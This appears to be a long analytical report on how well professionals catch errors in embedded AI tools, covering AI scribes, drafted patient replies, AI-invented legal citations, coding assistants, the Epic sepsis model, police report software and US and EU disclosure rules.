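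One possible explanation is that many physicians considered how often patients recovered on the drug, but not how many would have recovered without it. Their ratings for the highly sensitive patients are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. People make this mistake even when no AI is involved. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, using a classification they did not explicitly attribute to AI. This again fits the objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

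Physicians with a more favourable view of AI did not follow the label more than other physicians did. Choosing sceptical reviewers might therefore help little, at least for this kind of task.

Because the disease was invented, the physicians could not use anything they would normally know about a case, and participants on the survey platform self-reported that they were doctors. The task was also more like using a risk score than checking a drafted letter. But it was easier than real work in one respect, because these physicians learned the outcome of every decision immediately, whereas a doctor who answers a message may never hear from the patient again.

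### What planted errors leave open

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong. Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of their drafts, Qazi and colleagues in half of the cases for one group, and Goulas and colleagues in every grade. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a real feature fails, and a hospital would need that estimate as well as a catch rate to work out how many bad replies reach its patients. A doctor who misses two thirds of the errors lets through about one bad reply in every 1,000 if 0.2% of the drafts are wrong, and 50 times as many if 10% are wrong.

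If people become less alert when errors are rare, the experiments could make professionals look better at checking a reliable product than they are. But a researcher who wants subtle errors may plant ones that are harder to spot than those a real system makes.

One advantage of planting errors is that the results don't go out of date merely because AI improves. The radiologists in Dratsch's study, for example, were responding to suggestions that no AI had produced. However, a newer system's wrong suggestions may be better written, and users may trust them more.

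It is also unclear whether people behave the same way when the stakes are real. Participants knew that their mistakes would not harm a patient or fail a student. A doctor who could harm someone or lose her licence might read more carefully, but she would also be reading dozens of messages between appointments, with nobody checking how well she did it. Experiments remove both the danger and the pressure, and it is hard to say which matters more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations.

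*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot before the visit with those of physicians whose patients had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting what the AI wrote, but they would have got the same result if the AI had mostly agreed with what the physicians already thought. The trial therefore doesn't show what those physicians would have done with a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot.

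## What happens to AI errors in ordinary work

In ordinary work the stakes and the time pressure are real, but usually nobody knows which AI outputs were wrong. Researchers who study embedded features in use therefore count how often professionals edit a draft, how many errors they say they find, or how many errors someone else discovers later. These counts are easy to mistake for the share of errors that professionals catch, which can't be calculated without knowing the total number of errors.

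### Visit notes written from a recording

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the patient's record. The doctor then corrects the draft and signs it. She should be well placed to spot mistakes because she was in the room, unlike a doctor covering a colleague's inbox.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually within a few hours of the visit. The physicians found that 18% of the rated drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained something nobody had said, and 9.3% misreported something that came up in the visit. In one case, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as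 the patient's.

About two thirds of the drafts had no errors, and most of the errors in the rest were minor. But 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan.

If the same share held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained a serious error. The pilot doesn't show how many of those errors the physicians removed before signing. The ratings also include only errors that the physicians noticed. A physician who had forgotten that her patient mentioned losing weight would have rated a draft that omitted the weight loss as complete.

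A larger pilot in Hawaii has the same limitation. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) describe 79 clinicians who produced more than 25,600 notes with a scribe built into their record system. The evidence on safety is the clinicians' own ratings of 494 notes, about 2% of the total. They gave 87% of these notes one of the top two grades for accuracy and about 5% one of the bottom two.

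The Hawaii pilot also gives a reason to be cautious about users' self-reports. Before it began, 25 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. Yet the software's logs for the most frequent users, who should have gained the most, show after-hours work falling by less than four minutes a day, which could easily be chance. If clinicians can misjudge their working hours by this much, they may also misjudge how carefully they read.

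*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports the best survey of AI scribe users in Britain. It covered 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 were using a scribe. Among these users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. Nearly two thirds of them saw at least 26 patients a day. With 26 patients, that error rate means about three to eight flawed notes a day.

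Of the users, 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. The other 43% did so less often, but they didn't necessarily leave errors in the record, since some may seldom have found any. Half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor, while 14% said the errors had significant to critical implications. The users were early adopters, who may view the tools more favorably than their colleagues would.

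Doctors do catch some serious mistakes. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe a draft that gave a patient the transplant history of the patient's spouse, and another that included a chemotherapy order for a different patient, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss. Anyone who had been present could see these were wrong. Pollet, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) also found that AI scribe users in a large American hospital system had reported transcription errors that could endanger patients.

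Other errors get through. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found AI scribes recording the wrong drugs and diagnoses. Once a doctor has signed such a note, the next doctor, who wasn't in the room, has little reason to doubt it.

### When the doctor never understood the original

Having been present at a visit helps a doctor less in checking an AI scribe's notes if the doctor doesn't speak the patient's language. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) had medical students act out five visits with a Spanish-speaking patient, an English-speaking clinician and an interpreter who made 20 scripted mistakes in total. The researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. One carried 11 of the mistakes (55%)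 into its notes, and the other carried 12 (60%).

The scribes did worst when the interpreter misreported what the patient said. Of ten such mistakes, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. In one scene, the patient said he did not hear well and sometimes had ringing in his ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and one scribe then wrote that there were "no other hearing problems".

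A doctor who doesn't speak Spanish cannot catch this error by reading the note carefully, because she would check it against her memory of the visit, which relies on the same interpreter. Among the British GPs, 31% said errors were more frequent when the patient's first language was not English, but they could report only errors they recognised.

Sometimes an AI scribe did better than the interpreter. A parent said in Spanish that her child wheezed, and the interpreter left this out, but one of the products included it in the note. A conscientious doctor who never heard about the wheezing might mistake it for an AI error and delete it, making a correct note less accurate by checking it.

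The most worrying case is one that the study counts as a success. The clinician told the patient to take Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four, and both scribes wrote six. The notes accurately record what the clinician said, so she would have no reason to change them, but a real patient would have taken the drug too often.

This was a small test with scripted dialogue, run in August 2025 on products that change often. Two or three of the cases are also debatable, and a stricter definition of a repeated mistake lowers the rates to 45% and 55%. But the doctor would be unable to recognise these mistakes however rare they were.

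### Drafted replies that few people use

Doctors in live pilots did not use most of the replies that AI drafted for them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three American pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the second pilot, they used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. Doctors in Groningen started from the draft more often, but Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that the rate differed widely between specialties, with neurologists doing so 95% of the time and oncologists 21%.

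Low uptake gives some protection against AI errors. If a doctor discards a draft containing a wrong dose, the error doesn't reach the patient unless it influences what she writes instead.

However, this only protects patients from drafts that look bad. A doctor who glances at a draft and decides to use it has chosen it for its fluency and relevance, but a fluent, relevant draft can still recommend the wrong drug. The protection will also shrink if better drafts persuade doctors to use more of them. In the pilot where clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, use rose to 35.8% after nurses had joined.

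A Dartmouth study from July 2026, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues), helps to explain why doctors rewrite so much. It compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. For each pair, a program counted the content that matched, the content the clinician would have had to delete, and the content they would have had to add. The researchers used these counts to calculate how much editing a draft would save. The best system would have saved about 26%.

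Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the study as though doctors had edited AI drafts in a working portal, but the hospital network did not allow the models to be used on live messages. The 26% is therefore an estimate of how much editing doctors would have done. The study did not measure time either. Timothy Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft would help doctors substantially only if they had to edit less than 30% of it.

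The study's most useful finding for oversight is that clinicians asked the patient about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while only 2% of drafts from small AI models without special training included such questions. A medical assessment appeared in 89% of the models' drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. Drafts from larger models, or ones trained for the task, may include more questions.

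In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft reply said the medication might require changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The diet advice contained nothing obviously false, so a doctor who checked the draft only for false statements could have approved it.

### Why an edit rate is not a catch rate

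The Groningen team took editing as a sign of safe use. Seegmiller and colleagues inadvertently tested this idea when they asked three clinicians to answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. A colleague's reply would have saved 24% of the editing, slightly less than the best AI draft. Competent clinicians would therefore rewrite most of one another's sound replies, so most of their changes to an AI draft may also reflect preference.

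The Davis figures support the same conclusion. About 68% of the drafts that physicians rated had no flaw, but physicians left only 15% of drafts unedited. If the two samples are comparable, physicians edited more than half of all drafts even though those drafts had no flaw. Physicians also varied widely in how much they edited. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%.

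Some of this editing goes beyond polishing. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 notes that clinicians in California had edited. Of the 713 edits, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses (an edit could fall into several categories). Only about 7% concerned tone or degree of certainty. This is evidence that clinicians engage with the medical content of a draft, but many of the edits added detail to a statement that was already true, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Comparing drafts with final notes also cannot reveal an error that appears in both.

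To find those errors, someone has to check the final note against what happened. Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow, told The Hospitalist that there was no current research on AI-drafted notes after clinicians had edited them. A trial published in October 2026 has begun to provide some. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers at a children's emergency department compared 58 AI-drafted discharge documents with 59 that staff had assembled from standard templates.

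Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%). They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the AI had added (82%), but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly (27%). The hospital could not have worked out either catch rate from the high edit rate.

A likely reason is that clinicians remember the child and notice a finding they didn't make, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss because it appears where they expect their own words. For example, "BS normal" can mean that breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar were normal. All three are plausible in a discharge letter, and a clinician who reads the wrong one may not remember which she meant.

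Because the numbers are small, the true catch rate for abbreviations could be anywhere from about 11% to 50%. None of the errors left in the final records was serious, but with 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in 20 documents.

If catch rates differ this much between kinds of error, a single catch rate for "the doctor" makes little sense. These clinicians caught 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%. If the vendor eliminated unsupported statements and nothing else changed, the documents would be more accurate and the clinicians just as attentive, but the overall catch rate would fall to 27%, because fixing the obvious errors leaves the ones users are worst at finding.

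The most encouraging figure on human review comes from an older technology, speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and medicine, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is far better than any result in the experiments with planted errors.

There are two reasons not to expect the same from a doctor using an AI scribe. First, speech recognition software transcribes speech, so its mistakes are often odd words mid-sentence, while a scribe writes fluent prose and can leave things out. Second, "human review" may involve people other than the doctor. In Zhou and colleagues' (2018) study of dictated notes, professional transcriptionists corrected the text before the doctor signed it. Most hospitals buy a scribe to avoid that step.

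Careful review also takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 26 patients a day would spend almost two hours editing. In Hawaii, the frequent users spent a total of 5.6 minutes per appointment on notes.

Some researchers search for errors themselves instead of relying on users. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in the output of three scribes already in use, lists 618 findings, some overlapping. Such a census can be used to estimate p, the share of outputs that are wrong before review. A hospital that also had the signed versions of the same notes could work out its catch rate without planting errors.

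### Invented cases in court

Errors by lawyers are easier to count because opponents and judges look for them. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, typically citations to cases that do not exist. The database passed 500 decisions in late 2025 and has grown since.

The total is hard to interpret as a measure of lawyers' oversight. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, and many of the errors came from general chatbots rather than software made for lawyers. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI output, or how many false citations lawyers removed before filing. The database does show that some lawyers file false citations that a one-minute search would have exposed, despite a professional duty to verify them and the threat of sanctions and public embarrassment.

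*Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance dispute in a federal court in California, shows how AI errors can go unchecked even in well-staffed firms. A lawyer used AI to outline a brief. His tools included CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, both made for legal work, and Google Gemini. He sent the outline to lawyers at a second firm, who used it in the brief without knowing that AI had helped produce it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the matter wrote that the brief had at first persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and that he discovered the problem when he looked up the cases to learn more.

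Each firm had competent people with enough time to check 27 citations, but they had no clear idea of who was supposed to do it. Critics of layered oversight point to this risk. It is unclear which of the three tools generated the fake cases.

Specialised tools do make mistakes. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested several commercial research products on about 200 legal questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false or wrongly sourced answers to more than 17% of them, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for about a third. Vendors have since replaced the underlying models several times, so these figures are out of date.

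Magesh and colleagues found that the tools sometimes misstated the law and sometimes cited a real case that did not support the claim. A lawyer who only checks that each case exists would miss the second kind of error, because the link in the software opens a genuine judgment. To catch it, she has to read the judgment, which is the work she hoped to avoid. Charlotin's database probably contains only a small share of these errors, because an opponent also has to read the case to notice them. If vendors eliminate invented cases, the number of scandals may fall much faster than the number of errors.

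### Code that developers approve

Programmers, unlike doctors and lawyers, can run the AI's output and see whether it works. Automated tests can repeat the check every time the code changes, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But a test only covers what someone thought to test, so code can pass every test and still let one customer read another's data.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar and colleagues (2024) recorded 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, and had them label what they were doing at each moment. The programmers spent more than a fifth of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions. Sometimes they accepted a suggestion and planned to check it later. This can be sensible, since code is often easier to judge once it is in place. But a programmer who is interrupted may never go back to check it, and nothing on the screen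 distinguishes checked lines from unchecked ones.

In a 2026 Sonar survey of more than 1,000 developers, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it to the project's shared record of changes. Sonar sells software for checking code, so it benefits if companies worry about this, and some developers who did not always check may have relied on tests or a colleague's review. Still, the gap suggests that distrust alone does not make people check.

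Newer assistants also edit files, install packages and run commands for the programmer, and many ask permission first by default. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding assistant approved 93% of permission requests. It argued that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

The 93% approval rate is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, for the same reason that an edit rate doesn't prove vigilance. Most requests are harmless, so an attentive user would approve most of them too. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who refuses 7% of requests could be refusing every dangerous one or none of them, and in either case more than 98% of her refusals would be of harmless requests. To find out how well users protect themselves, researchers would need to know how often users approved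 the dangerous ones.

At that rate, a programmer who receives 50 requests a day would get a dangerous one about once a month. Catching it is hard because she would have to read roughly a thousand requests carefully, and each one interrupts her work.

### What the hotline workers had

In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of the Allegheny County hotline, workers were less likely to follow a risk score when a fault had made it wrong. This is still the best evidence that professionals resist a feature's errors in ordinary work.

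De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so the workers did not avoid its errors simply by ignoring it. They used the scores but deviated from them more often when the scores were wrong. This is what justified reliance should look like, and almost no other field study has shown it. The errors had not been planted, no experimenter was watching, and the workers apparently did not know that the software had a fault.

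Unlike most people who use embedded features, these workers had information from outside the tool, namely the call itself and the family's records. The fault had corrupted some of the data that went into the score, but the workers could look at the underlying history. If the score had been wrong because of something that neither the caller nor the records revealed, they would have had nothing to check it against.

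The hotline's tool also produced only a score, so workers still had to listen to the call, look up the family and decide whether to investigate. They didn't need extra time for oversight, because the information that exposed a bad score was the same information they needed for their decision. A drafting feature, by contrast, does part of the professional's work, so checking it properly can mean redoing the work the software was supposed to save. If the hotline's software had written a summary of each call and a recommendation to sign, workers might have formed less of a view of their own.

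Finally, they had the authority to disagree, which many of the Polish job advisers had only formally. Where an override needed a supervisor's approval, that authority presumably also depended on the supervisor's willingness to listen to reasons.

The study can't show which of these advantages mattered most, since all the workers had all of them. Other professions have them in different combinations. Lawyers can look up every citation and have full authority to delete it, so when a false one gets through, it is usually because nobody took the time to check. Programmers can test much of what they receive, but the stream of requests wears down their attention. Doctors who use an AI scribe have their own memory of the visit, which helps them catch invented statements more than omissions of details they have also forgotten. A doctor working through an interpreter may be unable to tell that the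 note is wrong, even with ample time and full authority to correct it.

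## Whether users can see enough to judge the feature

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could check a score against the call and the family's records without knowing much about the software. Users with less to compare an output against need to know more about the feature itself, such as what it read and how often it is wrong.

### Five things a feature can hide

When people call an AI system opaque, they usually mean that nobody can follow its reasoning. An embedded feature can also hide simpler facts, some of which users can discover without help.

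To judge an AI feature's output, people need to know that AI produced it. The end user normally knows, because she pressed a button or the draft carries a label, but the people who receive her work may not. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers at one firm used an outline from a lawyer at another firm without knowing that AI had produced it. They could have found out only by asking the lawyer who sent it.

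Users can't always tell which model and version they are using. GitHub Copilot lets programmers pick a model by name, but vendors of legal research products have replaced the underlying models several times since Magesh and colleagues tested the products in 2024. A lawyer who checked a product before one of these changes may notice that its answers read differently afterwards, but she can't tell from their style whether they are more accurate.

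Users also cannot always see what data a feature has used. Epic's original model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, used whether a clinician had ordered antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis, ordered antibiotics and then saw a high score might have taken it for a second opinion, even though it partly reflected her own. Users sometimes discover an input by accident when it causes an obvious error, but a plausible error is harder to spot. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing report-writing software when it produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film had been playing in the background.

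Users usually cannot tell how the system reached its result. The maker of COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, treats its formula as a trade secret, so judges saw a defendant's scores but not how much each fact about him had counted. Even a language model's vendor cannot fully trace why the model wrote a particular sentence. A user can ask the model to explain the sentence, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced it.

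Finally, users may not know how often the feature is wrong in their own workplace. They can learn part of this from experience, but often not the most important part.

A busy user doesn't need all five facts. As with a laboratory result, the inputs and the local error rate matter more to the user than the hidden reasoning, which gets most of the attention.

### The Epic sepsis model

By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model, which calculated a score from data in the patient's record and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Epic told customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

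Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%.

A nurse who responded to 50 of these alerts would have found sepsis about six times, and could have worked out that most alerts were false. She would have had more trouble learning about the cases the model missed. Nothing appears on the screen when the model fails to raise an alert, and a doctor who has just diagnosed sepsis has little reason to check whether there was one.

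But staff most needed to know about the missed cases. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all stays and 5.4% of stays without an alert, so the absence of an alert was hardly any reassurance. A doctor who relied on Epic's figures would have thought it meant more. A one-sentence warning about this might have helped her more than a complete description of the model.

Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to the hospital, which it said hospitals should do before using it on patients. If the model needs that tuning, that is another reason not to assume the vendor's figures apply to any particular hospital.

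In 2022 Epic released an overhauled version of the model that relied less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. A 2024 study at Michigan suggests why the change was necessary. The original model did best once clinicians already suspected an infection, when they least needed it. Its AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted every score during a patient's stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

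A correct local figure can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% across 24 American hospitals. Some of those patients were sicker than usual, so part of the increase may have been justified. But staff could no longer rely on what they had learned before the pandemic about how seriously to take an alert.

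### What remains of an AI police report

Axon, an American company that makes body cameras and Tasers, launched Draft One in 2024. The software turns the audio from a police officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer completes, edits and signs. While reviewing the draft, the officer knows that AI wrote it and can compare it with memory, or with the recording if there is time to play it.

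Later, there may be no AI draft to compare with the final report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not store the original draft. Officers pasted the text into their department's own system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. An Axon product manager said the company designed it this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors.

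Suppose a signed report says that a suspect threatened the officer, but nobody can hear a threat on the recording. Without the software's draft, a defence lawyer cannot tell whether the software invented the threat or the officer added it from memory. A year later the officer may not know either. A log showing that he used Draft One that evening doesn't show where the threat came from.

The department also cannot calculate its officers' catch rate without the missing drafts. The researchers at the children's emergency department could calculate one for clinicians only because they had both the drafts and the edited documents.

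Police departments don't keep officers' own rough drafts, but an officer who wrote every word of a report himself can answer questions about all of it in court. If he signed an AI-generated draft instead, he may be defending sentences he only skimmed.

Since January 2026, a California law has required police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The official report must disclose that AI helped write it, and the department must record who used the AI and which recordings it worked from. These rules allow a supervisor or a court to check later what an officer changed, but they don't make him read more carefully when he signs.

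### A label with 31 entries

For almost two years, the United States has tried to make software vendors tell users more. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies patient record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, vendors of certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes".

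Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes what a tool's label covered. Users could look up who had built the tool, who had funded it, which patients it was for, and its known risks. The label also described the training data, how the developers had validated the tool, how well it performed, and how they would monitor and maintain it. Vendors separately had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

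The information had to be in plain language, but it didn't have to appear beside the score. Vendors could provide it through "direct display, drill down, or link out", according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary by a health technology association. A doctor might therefore see a number on her screen and have to follow a link to learn anything about it. She usually couldn't change the tool's settings either, because the regulation, reproduced in *Decision support interventions* (2024), allowed only a limited set of users, identified by role, to configure these tools.

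The label described the kind of data a tool used but not which facts about a patient had raised her score. It had entries for how well the tool performed on the hospital's own data and for testing on data from outside the original source, but the vendor could mark either entry as unavailable.

Blank entries can still be informative. If a hospital choosing a sepsis model had seen that nobody had tested it on outside patients, it would have had good reason to run its own test before switching on the alerts. A doctor who found the same blank entry during a night shift could have done little except trust the alerts less.

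### Why ONC is removing the label

ONC has now abolished the requirement through *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5 that aims to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. According to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, with a few amendments following on 1 January. From 28 December, vendors no longer have to display source attributes or keep them up to date. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also removes the duty to manage risks, including the certification checks on whether vendors watch for declining accuracy.

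ONC gave its fullest reasoning when it proposed the change in the Federal Register (2025). Vendors had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to engage with the label during care. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any attribute. It also knew of no case in which the label had led a hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local data.

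That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the label had been in use for less than a year and published research usually takes longer than that. Clinicians' routine use of the label would also go unpublished. The vendors' software could have counted how often users opened it, as it does for other functions, and ONC could have asked for that count. Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC cites Epic's count of 66 million medications that its customers had reconciled with outside records. But vendors wanted the requirement removed, so they had good reason to publish a low count, and ONC cites none.

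When ONC introduced the label, it estimated that better sepsis detection alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, because hospitals would choose more accurate models. It now says it has found no evidence of such benefits. The lack of evidence is a better argument than the one about busy clinicians, since the savings depended on hospitals comparing products before buying them. But a hospital that already uses one company's record system may have few other sepsis models to choose from, however good the labels are.

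Other reasons had little to do with who read the label. ONC wanted to comply with a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American AI. Vendors complained that they had to meet requirements that other technology companies selling similar tools did not. Extending the requirements to those companies would also have fixed this unfairness, but ONC accepted that it lacked the authority to do so.

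Nonalgorithmic reports that most of the public comments on the label opposed removing it. Some commenters argued that its real readers were the teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety in hospitals. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with the removal. In the final rule, it again said that clinicians rarely opened the label during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care should address the safety of algorithms.

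ONC gave way on other parts of its plan. The original proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The EHR Association (2026), which represents record software vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Supporters of the rule can cite estimated savings of $1.55 billion from all the changes combined, of which the label accounts for only part.

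The removal is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's exemption for clinical software whose advice clinicians can review for themselves. About a week before the FDA published its January 2026 guidance, ONC, which is part of the same health department, argued that most clinicians lacked the time or background to use such information. If ONC is right, the exemption depends on a review that many clinicians won't do.

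### What vendors publish when no rule requires it

Veterinary medicine gives some idea of what vendors disclose voluntarily, because American law doesn't require AI tools for animals to be approved before sale. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) examined the public documents for 71 commercial products in November 2025 and scored each product on 25 items, such as the size of the training data, accuracy on an independent test set, known failures and instructions for users.

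The average product disclosed 6.4% of the 25 items, or between one and two. Forty-five of the 71 products disclosed none, so the other 26 averaged about four each.

Brundage also calculated a weighted score in which safety items counted three times as much as administrative ones, and validation items twice as much. The 19 imaging tools averaged 13.1%. The 47 generative and note-writing tools, which most resemble the drafting features in a doctor's or lawyer's software, averaged 1.8%. Seven of the imaging vendors published some evidence that they had validated their product, compared with one of the generative vendors. Only one of the 71 vendors described the species, breed, age or sex of the animals in its training data, or reported results for different groups of animals. A vet who treats mostly rabbits could not learn from the other 70 whether they had tested their products on rabbits.

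These scores measure what the public can read about the products, not how good the products are. Brundage looked only at documents anyone could get without buying the software, booking a demonstration or contacting the vendor, so some companies may tell paying customers much more. He gave no credit for an accuracy figure in an advertisement unless the vendor gave supporting details, such as the sample size. He also did all the scoring himself. When he rescored 14 products a week later, he got nearly the same results, which shows that he was consistent but not that another reviewer would have agreed with him.

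The low scores still show that vets have little published information about a tool they remain professionally responsible for using. They also suggest that competition alone doesn't push vendors to publish this information, at least when their customers are mostly small practices. A large hospital has more bargaining power and can ask for validation results before it signs a contract.

Vendors of office and coding software publish more, but it seldom helps a user judge a particular output. In its notes on Copilot features, Microsoft describes their intended uses and limitations and advises people to review the output. GitHub has similar pages, and the developers of the underlying models publish long model cards with scores on standard programming tests. These scores help a company compare models, but they don't show how often an assistant makes mistakes in that company's own code, which may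 be fifteen years old and full of undocumented exceptions. A programmer can at least run her own tests, but someone who asks an AI assistant to summarise a long email thread can check the summary only by reading the thread.

### Instructions for use under the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, and foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also explain the measures for human oversight under Article 14, the maintenance the system needs, and how to collect and interpret its logs. Where appropriate, they must also cover the training data and how well the system works for particular groups of people.

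This is stricter than the American label in that vendors must state an expected level of accuracy. But "where appropriate" gives them some discretion over how much to disclose about training data and different groups. A figure from the vendor's tests can also be accurate but misleading, as Michigan found with the sepsis model. The requirement to describe circumstances that affect accuracy might have helped, if Epic had foreseen them.

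The instructions required by Article 13 of the EU AI Act are for the deployer. A hospital will have to follow them under Article 26, but Article 13 doesn't require it to pass them on to the doctors who see the output. EU legislators may have assumed that few end users would read technical documents, or may have expected deployers to turn the instructions into training. The July 2026 amendments postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26, and even once Article 13 applies, it won't require instructions for features that aren't high-risk.

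### Who reads the documentation

No one seems to have published data on how often professionals open the documentation for an embedded AI feature, or on whether those who open it catch more errors. The nearest figures come from Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), which tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. A doctor has more reason to read about a sepsis alert than a shopper has to read a licence, but she also has patients to treat.

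Users are less likely to read about each feature when there are many of them. If all 50 of the Epic features that Memorial Health held off on had needed a label, a doctor would have had 1,550 entries to read, and some would have changed with every update.

Even a doctor who reads and remembers the label may not review drafts any better. She can't tell from a low error rate which drafts are wrong, and she might reasonably conclude that any given draft is probably fine. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the validation figure may have made oversight worse by leading participants to doubt themselves instead of the failing AI.

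Some short facts about specific ways a tool fails could change what a user does. A doctor who knows that the model misses two thirds of sepsis cases won't be reassured by the absence of an alert, and an officer who knows that the software picks up sound from the television will check who said what. A label with 31 entries may contain one or two such facts, but a busy user is unlikely to look for them.

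The people who choose and audit software have more time than its users and can act on more of what they read. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a guide from AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, notes that the attributes would also help organisations decide whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. A hospital committee could refuse to buy a model tested only on adults, but once the hospital had bought it, a paediatrician could only distrust its output. After December, hospitals that want this information will have to request it in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends.

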